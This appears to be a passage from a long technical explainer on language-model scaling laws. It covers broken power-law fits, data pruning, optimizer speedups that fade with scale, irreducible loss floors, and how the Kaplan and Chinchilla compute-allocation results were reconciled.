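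With enough breaks, such a formula can follow any smooth curve. It has three constants with no breaks, six with one and nine with two. Caballero and colleagues acknowledged this flexibility and tested how well the formula predicts points it was not fitted to. They fitted it to results at smaller scales, usually allowing one break, and predicted results at larger ones. It gave the best predictions on 69% of a set of image-classification tasks, compared with 14% for the most successful of four rival formulas. On language tasks the figures were 75% and 10%. The rivals included a plain power law and a power law with a floor.

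These results address the objection fairly well for a formula with one break. They still don't allow anyone to predict a break far beyond the data, because the factor for that break stays close to 1 across the existing points, which therefore contain almost no information about it. The image tests also used error rates on classification tasks, which are often less regular than pretraining loss. Caballero and colleagues say that loss on text like the training text typically follows a power law.

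### Sorscher's exponential curve

Claims of a better slope go back at least to *Beyond neural scaling laws* by Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022). They reasoned that most training examples must be redundant, because error falls so slowly as data is added. Under a power law, each tenfold increase in data removes the same share of the error. Discarding the redundant examples might replace this with an exponential decline, in which adding a fixed number of examples is enough to remove the same share each time.

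Sorscher and colleagues worked out the theory for a perceptron, a single artificial neuron, that learns to sort examples into two classes. When the examples are chosen at random, its error falls in inverse proportion to their number. The researchers then ranked the examples by difficulty and kept only the hardest. If they always kept the same fraction, the error fell exponentially at first but later returned to a power law with the same exponent as before. For the exponential fall to continue, they had to keep a smaller and smaller fraction as the collection grew. Image classifiers also improved faster than a power law when trained on three standard datasets pruned in this way.

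The horizontal axis of that result shows only the number of examples kept. Someone who keeps the hardest 1% must first collect and rank a hundred times as many, so the method saves training compute but not data. It also needs a good measure of difficulty. Sorscher and colleagues compared ten such measures on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Most did poorly, and the best ones took a lot of compute and needed a label for every image.

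In *Data pruning and neural scaling laws*, Ayed and Hayou (2023) later found a more basic problem with methods that score each example separately and keep the best-scoring ones. When these methods keep 30% of the data or less, most do worse than choosing at random. The exponential curve depends on pruning this heavily. Ayed and Hayou argue that these methods do worse because the hardest examples are not a representative sample, so the model learns a distorted version of the task. They proved that the resulting shortfall can persist even with unlimited data.

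Choosing 10% of the kept examples at random corrected the distortion in simple problems and gave promising results on images. Ayed and Hayou do not claim that this reliably beats random selection, let alone the power law. Sorscher's result shows that selection can change the slope under favourable conditions, but it gives little reason to expect an exponential curve in language-model pretraining, which neither study tested.

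### Growing a model during training

Chen and colleagues (2026) make a more modest claim about language models. They tested two changes to the Transformer meant to make better use of its depth. The first, model growth, starts training with a shallower network and copies its middle layers between halfway and four-fifths of the way through. The copies then learn separately. The second, the boundary operator, is a small calculation between groups of layers that rescales the representation passing through the network and adds back the output of the first group.

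| Change | Multiplier at 10¹⁸ FLOP | Multiplier at 10²⁰ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary operator alone | 1.12 | 1.25 |
| Growth, compared with the same design without it | 1.09 | 1.16 |
| Growth, boundary operator and extra depth together | 1.30 | 1.55 |
| Separate weights for repeated layers, compared with shared ones | 1.08 | 1.06 |

The first three multipliers rise with compute, which indicates a steeper slope. The last stays nearly constant, as does the gain of about 1.08 from making the network deeper. These two results serve as controls, because they show that the procedure doesn't produce rising multipliers for every change.

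The differences in slope are small. A rise from 1.09 to 1.16 over a hundredfold increase in compute implies a slope only about 1.4% steeper. If the slope is near 0.15, that is a difference of 0.002, while Chen and colleagues report a standard error below 0.001 for each fitted slope. The combined method's slope is about 4% steeper, which makes it a safer example of a changed slope than growth alone.

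They also trained a 7.4-billion-parameter model with the combined method, using eight times the largest compute in their fits. Its loss was 0.03 below the prediction. At that budget, they estimate a multiplier of 1.8 over a standard Transformer, and they project 2.7 at 10²⁵ FLOP. Both figures also rely on extending the standard Transformer's line, and the large run confirms only the combined method's line.

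The proposed explanation is that compute-optimal models get deeper as budgets grow, and deeper networks waste a larger share of their layers. If so, fixing this waste would save a growing share of the compute. One experiment supports this idea, because the boundary operator's advantage stopped growing when models got wider but not deeper.

The slope improvement also depended on careful tuning. When Chen and colleagues trained the boundary-operator model with the standard Transformer's settings, the loss of one small model rose by only 0.0078, but across the range of sizes the slope improvement disappeared.

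### From LSTMs to Transformers

The switch from LSTMs to Transformers seems to have changed the slope much more. Gundlach and colleagues measured a slope of 0.067 against compute for an LSTM, 0.089 for their "retro" Transformer and 0.093 for the modern one. The modern slope is 39% steeper than the LSTM's, so each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies its compute advantage by about 2.4. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5.

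This doesn't directly contradict the parallel lines that Hestness, Bansal and their colleagues found for different architectures. They plotted error against the amount of data, while Gundlach and colleagues plotted it against compute.

A slope that depends on architecture could help explain why efficiency gains measured at small scale fall far short of an estimate of total algorithmic progress. That earlier estimate put the gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold. Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than 100-fold at small budgets, but when they extended their fitted lines to a typical 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the total rose to 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that total came from the move to Transformers and a better split of compute between model size and data, two changes whose value grows with compute.

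The figure of 3,360 is very uncertain because it extrapolates results from models with fewer than 30 million parameters across several powers of ten. If the gap between the LSTM and Transformer slopes were 25% smaller or larger, with the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP unchanged, the total could be as low as 485 or as high as 35,860. Researchers have also put far less work into scaling LSTMs well, and better settings might narrow the gap. It is much safer to conclude that large models gained more than small ones than to rely on any particular total.

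If gains depend on scale, so does the measured pace of progress. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of mixture-of-experts models, Transformers that use only part of the network for each token, trained with more compute every year. These models are always twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer, but their efficiency compared with an LSTM grows by about 63% a year. That growth comes from the added compute, without any new invention, because the models' scaling line was already diverging from the LSTM's.

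### When a new optimizer's advantage fades

Some improvements shrink with scale. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW with ten other optimizers on models from 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. Speedup was defined as the number of tokens AdamW needs to reach a given loss divided by the number the other optimizer needs. The best optimizers, including Muon and SOAP, had a speedup of up to 1.4 on the smallest models but only about 1.1 at 1.2 billion parameters. A scaling law fitted to 16 runs predicted that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

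Earlier reports had claimed twofold speedups partly because their baseline was weak. In a widely copied recipe for 100-million-parameter models, adjusting AdamW's learning rate alone made it twice as fast. A separate comparison, *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), also found that SOAP's lead over AdamW was smaller at 720 million parameters than in smaller models.

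However, when Wen and colleagues kept the model the same size and trained it on more text, the best optimizers' speedup grew. The new optimizers thus seemed to have a worse return on model size but a better return on data. Developers usually increase both, so the speedup's decline with model size doesn't by itself determine the slope on the compute-optimal frontier.

A speedup that shrinks with scale is easy to mistake for a broken scaling law. Suppose AdamW's slope is 1/6 and a new optimizer's compute multiplier over AdamW falls from 1.4 to 1.1 as compute grows a hundredfold. Three-quarters of the gain in speed is gone, yet over that range the new optimizer has cut its reducible loss by 52%, close to AdamW's 54%. AdamW's line has not moved, and the new optimizer's line may not have a break either, since a straight line that starts lower and is slightly shallower gives the same result. If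 both lines stay straight, they cross after roughly another sixfold increase in compute, and beyond that point a developer can switch back to AdamW and get the loss its original scaling law predicts.

### Theory against a fading gain

Some theory predicts that Muon's advantage grows with scale rather than fades. Ramani and Jain studied a simplified model in which the data vary a lot in some directions and very little in others. Plain gradient descent learns the high-variance directions quickly but has barely begun to learn the rest when training ends. Muon-like optimizers learn the directions at more similar speeds, so a larger model can use more of its capacity. For data meant to resemble language, the slope against model size was 0.31 for their stand-in for Muon, 0.16 for their stand-in for AdamW and 0.12 for plain gradient descent. *Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (2026) derives a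 similar advantage in a model that memorizes facts. Its loss falls roughly as 1/T² with training time T under Muon, but more slowly than 1/T under gradient descent.

With a steeper slope, Muon's multiplier should grow with scale. Ramani and Jain offer four possible reasons why Wen and colleagues saw it shrink:

- The models may be too small to show the long-run slope.
- Real networks learn their own internal features, which may do part of the optimizer's work as they grow.
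- Larger models may encounter data whose variation is more even.
- The studies may have tuned their optimizers differently.

Ramani and Jain think the first two are most likely and suggest that the slope advantage is real at moderate scale but weakens, possibly to zero.

That suggestion doesn't fully explain the measurements. If Muon's slope advantage shrank to zero, its multiplier would level off. For the multiplier to fall from 1.4 to 1.1, Muon's slope has to be shallower than AdamW's over that range. Learned features could cause this, but only if they helped AdamW enough to make its line temporarily steeper than Muon's.

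The simplified model also exaggerates the contrast. For the largest models on language-like data, the loss under gradient descent was still about 86% above the best achievable at that size, so part of gradient descent's shallow slope reflects unfinished training. In small Transformers, Gundlach and colleagues found little difference in slope between AdamW and plain stochastic gradient descent.

### Tuning as the cause of the fading

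The fourth explanation has the most direct experimental support. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, which reported the steady 1.4-fold advantage, used the same model shapes as Wen and colleagues. The two settings that matter most are the learning rate and the weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every step. When the experimenters left both unchanged as models grew, the advantage quickly disappeared. When they adjusted Muon's settings by a rule that works well for AdamW, its multiplier fell below 1.1 at 1.4 billion parameters.

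Wen and colleagues tuned the optimizers extensively on models of up to about 520 million parameters and used the results to predict good settings for 1.2 billion. But they checked those predictions with a full search at the larger size only for AdamW. An error in Muon's predicted settings would have lowered its measured speedup at that size, where the speedup had faded most.

A follow-up with the same lead author supports the same conclusion. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) replaced weight decay with Hyperball, a rule that holds the size of each weight matrix constant. In many layers only the matrix's direction affects the output, so its size mainly determines how far each update turns it. With Hyperball, Muon's advantage at 1.2 billion parameters rose from about 10% to between 20% and 30%, and it increased with longer training.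 An 8-billion-parameter run finished with a loss 0.04 below AdamW's, although the team chose the settings for both runs by hand. Because Hyperball is a different recipe, these results don't refute the earlier forecast for ordinary Muon at 7 billion parameters, but they do show that the fading of Muon's advantage isn't a general limit on this kind of optimizer.

Even the direction of a trend can depend on tuning. *Tune the Baseline First* (2026) examined a version of Muon with modified weight decay. With the usual settings, its advantage over ordinary Muon shrank as models grew. Tuning both optimizers properly removed roughly nine-tenths of the advantage, and the remainder grew with model size. That growth was measured across only three model sizes, the largest with 15 million active parameters.

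The evidence at larger sizes comes from a different kind of model, one that generates media by removing noise. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found that Muon's advantage per training step stayed stable from 1.3 billion to 15 billion parameters. But each Muon step took longer, which cancelled part or all of the gain when running time was fixed.

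## The floor: why an unbroken law can look bent

Total loss flattens near the floor even when the law holds, so a flatter curve is weak evidence of a changed slope until someone has accounted for the floor. Leaving the floor out, or estimating it slightly wrong, can make the slope appear to change when it hasn't.

### Why text has a floor

Suppose that 70% of writers who begin a sentence with the same words continue it with "tea" and 30% with "coffee". A model that gives the two words exactly those probabilities has an average loss of 0.61. If it gives each word 50%, its loss is 0.69, and if it gives "tea" 90%, its loss is 0.76. Making the model larger cannot bring its loss below 0.61, because the writers themselves choose different words.

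That minimum is the entropy of the next word. Any loss above it is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones and is zero only when they match. The same split holds exactly for the average over a whole body of text:

loss = entropy + KL divergence

Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues applied this split to scaling laws in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020). They trained Transformers on images, video and mathematics problems, and a power law plus a constant fitted the loss in each case. They interpreted the constant as an estimate of the data's entropy and the power law as an estimate of the KL divergence, which assumes that a Transformer with unlimited data and size could match the true distribution exactly. For text they showed only the total loss, because they couldn't get a meaningful estimate of the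 entropy of language, even from GPT-3's results.

Researchers can calculate the floor in artificial settings. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained small Transformers to predict random walks through networks of points, where each step goes to a randomly chosen neighbour. At a point with 13 neighbours, about the average in one of their networks, a perfect predictor has a loss of ln 13, or 2.56.

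Loss in these experiments fell toward the floor as a power law, although the walks contained no power laws. This counts against the theory that slopes come from power laws in the data. The data still affected the slope. The exponent for model size was about 0.98 on artificial text in which each token depends only on the one before it, and about 0.50 on text generated by a two-layer Transformer.

### Floors that a different design can lower

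The entropy of the next word depends on how much of the earlier text the predictor can see. A character's name may be impossible to guess from the last 100 words but obvious from the whole chapter. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) measured how loss falls as models use more of the preceding tokens. With enough training data, different kinds of model converged on the same curve, which suggests that the entropy at each context length is a property of the text. *Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs* (2025) derives a lowest achievable loss that falls toward a finite limit as context grows, but it assumes that the limit is finite.

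A model with a fixed context length therefore has its own floor, which is higher than the entropy of the text given everything that came before. More parameters and training text can't lower that floor, but a longer context can. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) similarly divides the floor for tasks that companies want to automate into a "resolvable" part, which extra context removes, and a "subjective" part, which it doesn't. Scaling the model and its data lowers neither part.

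The architecture can also raise the floor. If a design can't represent the true distribution at any size, its loss levels off above the entropy. Barkeshli and colleagues fitted a floor of 2.80 for Transformers with two layers and 100 tokens of context, compared with 1.82 for the Chinchilla data. The two sets of models were trained on different text with different tokenizers, so depth and context may not explain the whole gap.

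Changing the tokenizer can move the floor without changing how predictable the text is. Longer tokens contain more information, so the floor per token is higher. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes of text removes this effect, since ordinary text tokenizers discard nothing. The tokenizer can still affect the loss indirectly, because a context window with a fixed number of tokens holds more text when the tokens are longer.

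Image encodings discard detail, so their floors can differ even when loss is measured per image rather than per token. Henighan and colleagues encoded images as either 256 or 1,024 tokens and fitted floors of 3.99 and 3.07 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural) per token, or about 1,020 and 3,140 nats per image.

### The apparent slope

On logarithmic axes, the slope of total loss is the percentage by which loss falls for each 1% increase in compute. To find it, differentiate L = E + A·C^(−α):

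dL/dC = −α·A·C^(−α−1)

Multiply by C/L to turn this into a ratio of percentages, drop the minus sign, and replace A·C^(−α) with L − E:

apparent slope = α·(L − E)/L

The fraction is the share of the total loss that scale can still remove. As that share shrinks, so does the apparent slope, while α stays the same.

Take L = 1.7 + C^(−1/6), with compute measured in units that make the reducible loss 1 at C = 1.

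| Compute | Total loss | Reducible loss | Apparent slope | True slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.70 | 1.00 | 0.062 | 0.167 |
| 100 | 2.16 | 0.46 | 0.036 | 0.167 |
| 10,000 | 1.92 | 0.22 | 0.019 | 0.167 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.80 | 0.10 | 0.009 | 0.167 |

The apparent slope falls nearly sevenfold even though the law never breaks. A straight line drawn through the first two total losses and extended to a million units of compute predicts a loss of 1.39, which no model could reach because it is below the floor. The actual loss of 1.80 would then look like a serious failure of scaling, although it is what the law predicts.

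Real measurements show the same effect. Henighan and colleagues trained models on photographs shrunk to 8 × 8 pixels, where the fitted floor was 3.12 nats per token and the slope for model size was 0.24. Their formula gives a billion-parameter model a reducible loss of 0.02 nats per token, or about 4 of the 600 nats for a whole picture. The apparent slope at that size is 0.0015, which looks flat on a chart of total loss. They found that their scaling laws often remained precise even when the reducible loss was much smaller than the floor.

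Over a limited range, formulas with and without a floor can be hard to tell apart. *a quick note on ai scaling asymptotes*, a blog post, compares Kaplan's 2020 law, which has no floor, with the Chinchilla law, whose floor is 1.69. At 10²⁰ FLOP, the post's version of Kaplan's law gives a loss of 2.64 and its version of the Chinchilla law gives 2.61. At 10²² FLOP the losses are 2.10 and 2.14, but at 10²⁴ they are 1.66 and 1.91, and at 10³⁰ they are 0.83 and 1.72. These figures are approximate because the post adjusts some terms to put both laws on one chart.

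### A wrong floor bends the line in either direction

Subtracting a floor fixes the problem only if it is the right floor. Suppose an analyst subtracts E′ when the true floor is E. The slope on the resulting chart is

α·(L − E)/(L − E′)

This is constant only if E′ = E. Forgetting the floor altogether is the case E′ = 0, which gives the apparent slope again.

If the loss is 1.80 and the true floor is 1.70, the reducible loss is 0.10. Assuming a floor of 1.75 halves it to 0.05, and assuming 1.65 raises it by half to 0.15. At the start of the curve, where the loss is 2.70, the same errors change the reducible loss by only 5%. The distortion grows with scale, so it looks like a change in the law.

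With the high floor, the charted slope rises from 0.175 to 0.333 over the millionfold increase in compute, as if scaling were getting more effective. With the low floor, it drops from 0.159 to 0.111, as if returns were fading. The high estimate will eventually prove impossible, because another 64-fold increase in compute brings the loss down to 1.75 and leaves no reducible loss to plot. An estimate that is too low never leads to this contradiction.

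Errors of this size occur in practice. DeepMind's original fit gave a floor of 1.69 for Chinchilla, while Barkeshli and colleagues got 1.82 when they fitted the same equation to the reconstructed Chinchilla data. At Chinchilla's compute budget, the original law implies a loss of roughly 1.93, so the reducible loss is 0.24 with a floor of 1.69 and 0.11 with a floor of 1.82.

Barkeshli and colleagues also fitted loss against model size for six Pythia models, all trained on 300 billion tokens, with and without a constant for the floor. Leaving out the constant changed the exponent by nearly a factor of two and made the mean squared error almost ten times as large. They conclude that a correct fit to total loss should be curved on logarithmic axes. Subtracting the floor before fitting requires an extremely accurate value for it, especially where little reducible loss remains, and researchers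 often can't get that value without fitting the full curve.

### How well anyone knows the floor

The floor for human text is still quite uncertain. *Know Your Limits* (Badger and Neligeorge, 2025) says that accurately estimating the entropy of language with ordinary language models is computationally infeasible for now. Training loss isn't a reliable estimate either, because a model can memorize its training text and push the loss below the text's entropy. In their experiments, models whose training loss did not fall below it did better on new text.

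In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) estimated a floor from five groups of public models. They used web text from August 2026 to reduce the chance that the models had trained on it, and assumed that all five groups shared one floor. They tried many candidate floors, refitted the scaling laws for each, and kept those that fitted nearly as well as the best.

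The best estimate of the floor was 0.317 nats per byte, with a range of 0.260 to 0.352. Values above 0.334 were impossible because DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base had already achieved that loss, so the range was cut off there. Depending on the true floor, between 0% and 22% of that model's loss could be reducible.

The choice of floor can reverse a conclusion. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also studied ensembles, groups of models that pool their predictions, and calculated the share of reducible loss that pooling removes. That share rose with model size for each of the three nonzero floors they compared, but with a floor of zero it fell for all four families of public models in that test.

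Even a well-fitted constant may not be a true limit. Researchers study how a model works using sparse autoencoders, small networks that reconstruct the larger model's internal activity from a few active features. A large enough autoencoder can reconstruct the activity perfectly. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) gives this as a reason to expect no floor, but reports that its fits were substantially worse without one.

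Part of GPT-2's activity may have little structure, and the loss on that part may fall very slowly with scale. The slope for model size was 0.04 on pure random noise, compared with about 0.26 on GPT-2's activity. Over a limited range, a loss that falls so slowly is hard to distinguish from a constant. The same could be true of text, in which case some of the fitted floor would be reducible.

### Are the lines really bending?

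Some people who say the lines are bending may be looking at total loss, which has to level off, instead of the KL divergence, which can keep halving forever.

Published scaling laws usually include a floor already, so leaving it out usually can't explain why a model falls short of the fitted law. The fitted value of the floor can still be wrong, perhaps because the smallest models don't follow the formula. But the fits might overestimate the floor as often as they underestimate it, in which case new models should beat the law about as often as they fall short of it.

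The objection holds for many recent fits but not for those of 2020. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) lists the missing floor among the causes of the 2020 study's biased estimate of how loss falls with compute. Even when a fit includes a floor, the estimate is more likely to be far too low than far too high, because the floor can't be higher than the lowest loss already achieved on new text, while its only sure lower limit is zero. The range from Ravanbakhsh and colleagues extends 0.057 below the best estimate but only 0.016 above it. Subtracting too low a floor makes an intact law appear to flatten.

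A wrong floor tends to distort comparisons between recipes less than it distorts forecasts. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder* (2026) compares models that process images through a separate encoder with models that take them in directly. Lowering the assumed floor reduced every fitted exponent, but on the mix of images and text, the design without an encoder had the steeper slope at every floor tested. The predicted budget at which one design would overtake the other was more sensitive to the floor.

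### When nearing the floor counts as a ceiling

A power law never reaches its floor, but each further reduction of the same size takes more compute. In the example with a slope of 1/6, lowering the loss from 1.80 to 1.79 takes 1.9 times as much compute, while lowering it from 1.72 to 1.71 takes 64 times as much. For someone who cares only about average loss, such as a developer of text-compression software, this is in practice a ceiling.

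A small drop in average loss can hide large gains in individual skills. Suppose a skill matters for one token in 10,000, and a larger model raises the probability of the right token there from 1% to 90%. The loss on those tokens falls by 4.5, but the overall loss falls by only 0.00045. At a total loss of 1.80, the next tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by about 0.032, as much as some 70 such gains combined.

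*Effective Frontiers* (2026) supports this view by treating scaling as learning ever rarer patterns. Suppose the k-th most common pattern occurs with frequency proportional to k^(−1.5), and a large model has learned all the patterns up to some rank. To halve its remaining loss, it must learn three times as many new patterns as it has learned so far. A small reduction in loss near the floor can therefore reflect a great deal of learning.

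The best experimental support comes from images. Henighan and colleagues trained models to predict the pixels of small pictures, then trained them further to recognize objects in photographs. Recognition kept improving with model size along a power law, even at sizes where the loss on pixels had nearly stopped falling. They suggested that the "last few bits" may contain important information about what a picture shows. But these models had extra training on the recognition task, and the result doesn't establish that language models gain valuable skills in the same way.

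*Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) agrees that the rare patterns are there but is pessimistic about how much scale it takes to learn them. On ordinary web text, a model learns forum styles and celebrity gossip long before any serious mathematics or AI research. More scale should still help with difficult mathematics, but the improvement becomes extremely slow. The essay proposes training on text in which the desired skills are common, so that a smaller model can learn them from less data.

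It also points out that good models often have a lower loss on difficult mathematics and code than on random web pages. A reader who understands a textbook can predict its text fairly well, but not a blogger's digressions or the names of the blogger's friends. Much of the floor may therefore come from details that nobody needs a model to predict, and the average floor for web text is a poor guide to how much mathematics models still have to learn.

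For some tasks, the floor on error is a real ceiling on performance. If people disagree about which answer is right, and the task requires more accuracy than that disagreement permits, neither scale nor extra context will help. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* recommends redefining such tasks so that a person handles the subjective part.

The evidence is inconclusive on whether gains near the floor are worth their cost for rare skills. A developer can learn more by measuring loss separately on text that depends on the skill, since the overall average could hide a large improvement there. On safety, Zhao warns that a smoothly falling average can also hide rare but catastrophic failures.

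## Bends caused by faulty experiments: from Kaplan to Chinchilla

Kaplan and colleagues, whose paper made scaling laws famous, noticed that two of their trends would contradict each other if both continued far enough. They concluded that their laws had to fail by the point where the lines crossed. Later experiments showed that this was a false alarm, caused mainly by how the team had counted the parameters of its smaller models and how it had trained them.

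### Two trends that had to cross

One trend related loss to compute, with the best model size at each budget, and had a slope of 0.050. The other related loss to the amount of text and had a slope of 0.095. Kaplan and colleagues measured this second trend by training a 36-layer model on subsets of their text and stopping each run when the loss on unseen text no longer fell. It gives the lowest loss that a given amount of text allows.

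Their compute-optimal models needed little extra text as they grew. Most of a tenfold increase in compute went to a larger model, and the number of tokens rose only 1.8-fold, or as C^0.26. The lowest loss that the text allows therefore falls as

(C^0.26)^(−0.095) = C^(−0.025)

The compute trend falls as C^(−0.050), which is twice as steep. If both lines continue, the predicted loss eventually drops below the lowest the text allows.

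Kaplan and colleagues put the crossing at about 10,000 petaflop-days of compute, or 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP. At that point, a model would have about a trillion parameters, train on about a trillion tokens and reach a loss of about 1.7 per token. They warned that these values could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, because the two lines are shallow and meet at a narrow angle, so a small change in either slope moves the crossing a long way. Their paper gives the optimal number of tokens as 4 × 10¹⁰·C^0.26 in one place and 2 × 10¹⁰·C^0.27 in another, with C in petaflop-days. Combined with their loss trends, the first formula puts the crossing near 100,000 petaflop-days and the second near 10,000.

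Kaplan and his colleagues thought the most obvious interpretation was that the laws break down at or before the crossing. But they also conjectured that the crossing marks the point where Transformer language models "reach maximal performance", so the idea that it was a limit of the architecture came from the paper itself. They suggested that models might have extracted all the reliable information in text by that point, which would make a loss of 1.7 a rough estimate of the floor.

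A blog post, *the scaling inconsistency*, discusses a milder interpretation of the same two lines, from OpenAI's follow-up paper on images, video and other data. It suggests a break in the trend, where other interpretations suggested a ceiling or a floor. The trend would soon "switch over" to one limited by the amount of data instead of model size. Scale would still help, but with a weaker slope.

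### Chinchilla's different split

Hoffmann and colleagues re-examined how to divide compute between model size and text. They trained more than 400 models and estimated the best split in three ways. First, they trained models of each size for four different lengths of time and found the run with the lowest loss at each of 1,500 compute levels. Second, they used the nine fixed budgets described earlier. Third, they fitted the two-variable law to the final losses from both sets of runs.

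| Method | Growth of model size | Growth of data | Effect of ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest loss across training curves | C^0.50 | C^0.50 | 3.2 times the parameters, 3.2 times the tokens |
| Fixed compute budgets | C^0.49 | C^0.51 | 3.1 times the parameters, 3.2 times the tokens |
| Fitted two-variable law | C^0.46 | C^0.54 | 2.9 times the parameters, 3.5 times the tokens |
| Kaplan's 2020 estimate | C^0.73 | C^0.27 | 5.4 times the parameters, 1.9 times the tokens |

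All three methods implied that model size and data should grow at about the same rate. Hoffmann and colleagues compared their rule with the 2020 rule in a small direct test at 10²¹ FLOP. They trained a model with 4.7 billion parameters, as the 2020 rule recommended, and one with 2.8 billion, as their own rule recommended. The smaller model finished with the lower loss.

The large test compared Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, with Gopher, which has 280 billion. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and Gopher scored 60.0%. Chinchilla did better in 51 of the subjects and had a lower loss on every part of the Pile, a large and varied collection of text.

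The comparison wasn't perfectly controlled, because Chinchilla also had a better optimizer, a slightly different tokenizer and a more precise stored copy of its parameters. With four times the training text, it was more likely to have seen some of the test passages, so Hoffmann and colleagues put less weight on the loss comparison than on the other tasks. But in the small test, both models used the same settings and the same split did better. Together with the three estimates, that result is strong evidence that Gopher was too large for its budget.

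### Why the crossing lost its force

The predicted crossing depended on data growing slowly. If data instead grows as C^0.50, the lowest loss that the text allows falls as

(C^0.50)^(−0.095) = C^(−0.0475)

This slope is almost as steep as the compute trend's C^(−0.050), so the lines are nearly parallel. If the 2020 loss trends are kept but the ratio is changed to Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter, the crossing moves from 10⁴ petaflop-days to beyond 10³⁶. If data grows faster than C^0.526, the lines never cross at larger scales, and the fitted two-variable law has data growing as C^0.54.

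The calculation shows that the contradiction came almost entirely from the rule for splitting compute between model size and data. The figure of 10³⁶ isn't a forecast, though, because it combines constants from two studies that used different text and tokenizers, and because a better split would also change the compute trend.

In Chinchilla's two-variable law, the predicted loss can't cross below the lowest loss that D tokens allow. That limit is E + B/D^β, and a model of finite size N is always above it by A/N^α. This holds whatever the constants are, so the lack of a contradiction isn't evidence for the law. The evidence against the 2020 split of compute between model size and data comes from the training runs.

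The 2020 results contained a clue that something was wrong. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that data must grow as C^0.54 to limit overfitting (learning details of the training text that don't carry over to new text). That exponent is very close to what Chinchilla's data later supported, and twice the one they recommended for compute-optimal training. They were right that their laws couldn't all hold, but the error was in their advice on how to spend compute.

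Under the new split, a trillion-parameter model would also need far more compute and data to be optimal. The 2020 crossing put it at 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP and a trillion tokens, while Hoffmann and colleagues estimated about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and 21 trillion tokens.

A commenter on *a quick note on ai scaling asymptotes* recalls people discussing at the time how the newer laws "apparently resolve the contradiction". Developers have since trained models well past the predicted crossing. Training GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, took about 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP. If GPT-4 took 70 times as much, it used about 25 times the compute at the crossing, yet the curve OpenAI had fitted to much smaller models still predicted its loss.

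### What went wrong in the small runs

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the model's parameters. Developers usually raise it gradually during a warmup period and then lower it until training ends. The 2020 study used one schedule for all its models, lowering the rate over about 130 billion tokens. Early in such a run, a model's loss is higher than it would have been with a shorter schedule, so short training looks less effective than it is.

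*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) tested this explanation by imitating the 2020 setup and then correcting its suspected faults one by one. The study includes more than 900 training runs, with models from 5 million to 901 million parameters. The table gives the results for RefinedWeb, a large collection of web text.

| Setup | Growth of model size | Best tokens per parameter, across budgets |
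|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the 2020 study | C^0.835 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Last layer's compute included | C^0.706 | 9 to 232 |
| Shorter warmup for smaller models | C^0.602 | 7 to 50 |
| Decay matched to each run | C^0.571 | 10 to 39 |
| Optimizer settings tuned, no decay | C^0.497 | 14 to 16 |

The starting exponent is higher than 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues also got 0.88 before they adjusted for their batch size (the amount of text the model processes before each update). When Porian and colleagues imitated that adjustment too, they got 0.717.

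The last layer turns the model's internal representation into a score for every possible next token. Leaving it out of the compute count understates compute by about 10% for the larger models and about 90% for the smallest. Small models then appear to need much less compute than they do, so they seem to be the best choice at small compute budgets. As budgets grow, the error shrinks, and the best model size appears to grow faster than it really does.

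The warmup lasted 1.57 billion tokens for every model. At small budgets, that was about as long as the optimal model's whole training run, or longer, so small models had to train for longer than was optimal to finish it. Porian and colleagues instead set each model's warmup to one token per parameter.

The large batch size was a similar problem, because it gave small models only a few hundred updates. Reducing it also required changing the learning rate and, for the smallest batches, a setting that controls how AdamW averages past gradients.

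Matching the decay to each run made little difference, which counts against Hoffmann and colleagues' explanation. The tuned models gave an exponent of 0.497 without any decay, very close to Chinchilla's. The other three corrections each account for about a third of the change, though their shares might differ if they were applied in a different order. On a second text collection, the exponent was 0.518 with settings tuned only on RefinedWeb.

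*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still gives the old explanation that the 2020 error came from measurements taken early in training, before the runs had finished. But the tuned experiment also used losses measured partway through runs, and its results still agreed with Chinchilla.

These faults affected the loss curve too. Shortening the warmup and tuning the optimizer lowered the loss a lot at small scale but only slightly at large scale. Without those corrections, the fitted line starts too high and falls too steeply, so a good large run will seem worse than predicted.

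### One unbroken law, counted in two ways

Pearce and Song, in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, explained most of the gap with a calculation. Embedding parameters turn each token into a list of numbers the rest of the model can use. Kaplan and colleagues left them out of the model's size because models of different depths then fell on a single clean line. Leaving them out makes little difference for a large model, but a Chinchilla-style model with 10 million other parameters has about as many embedding parameters.

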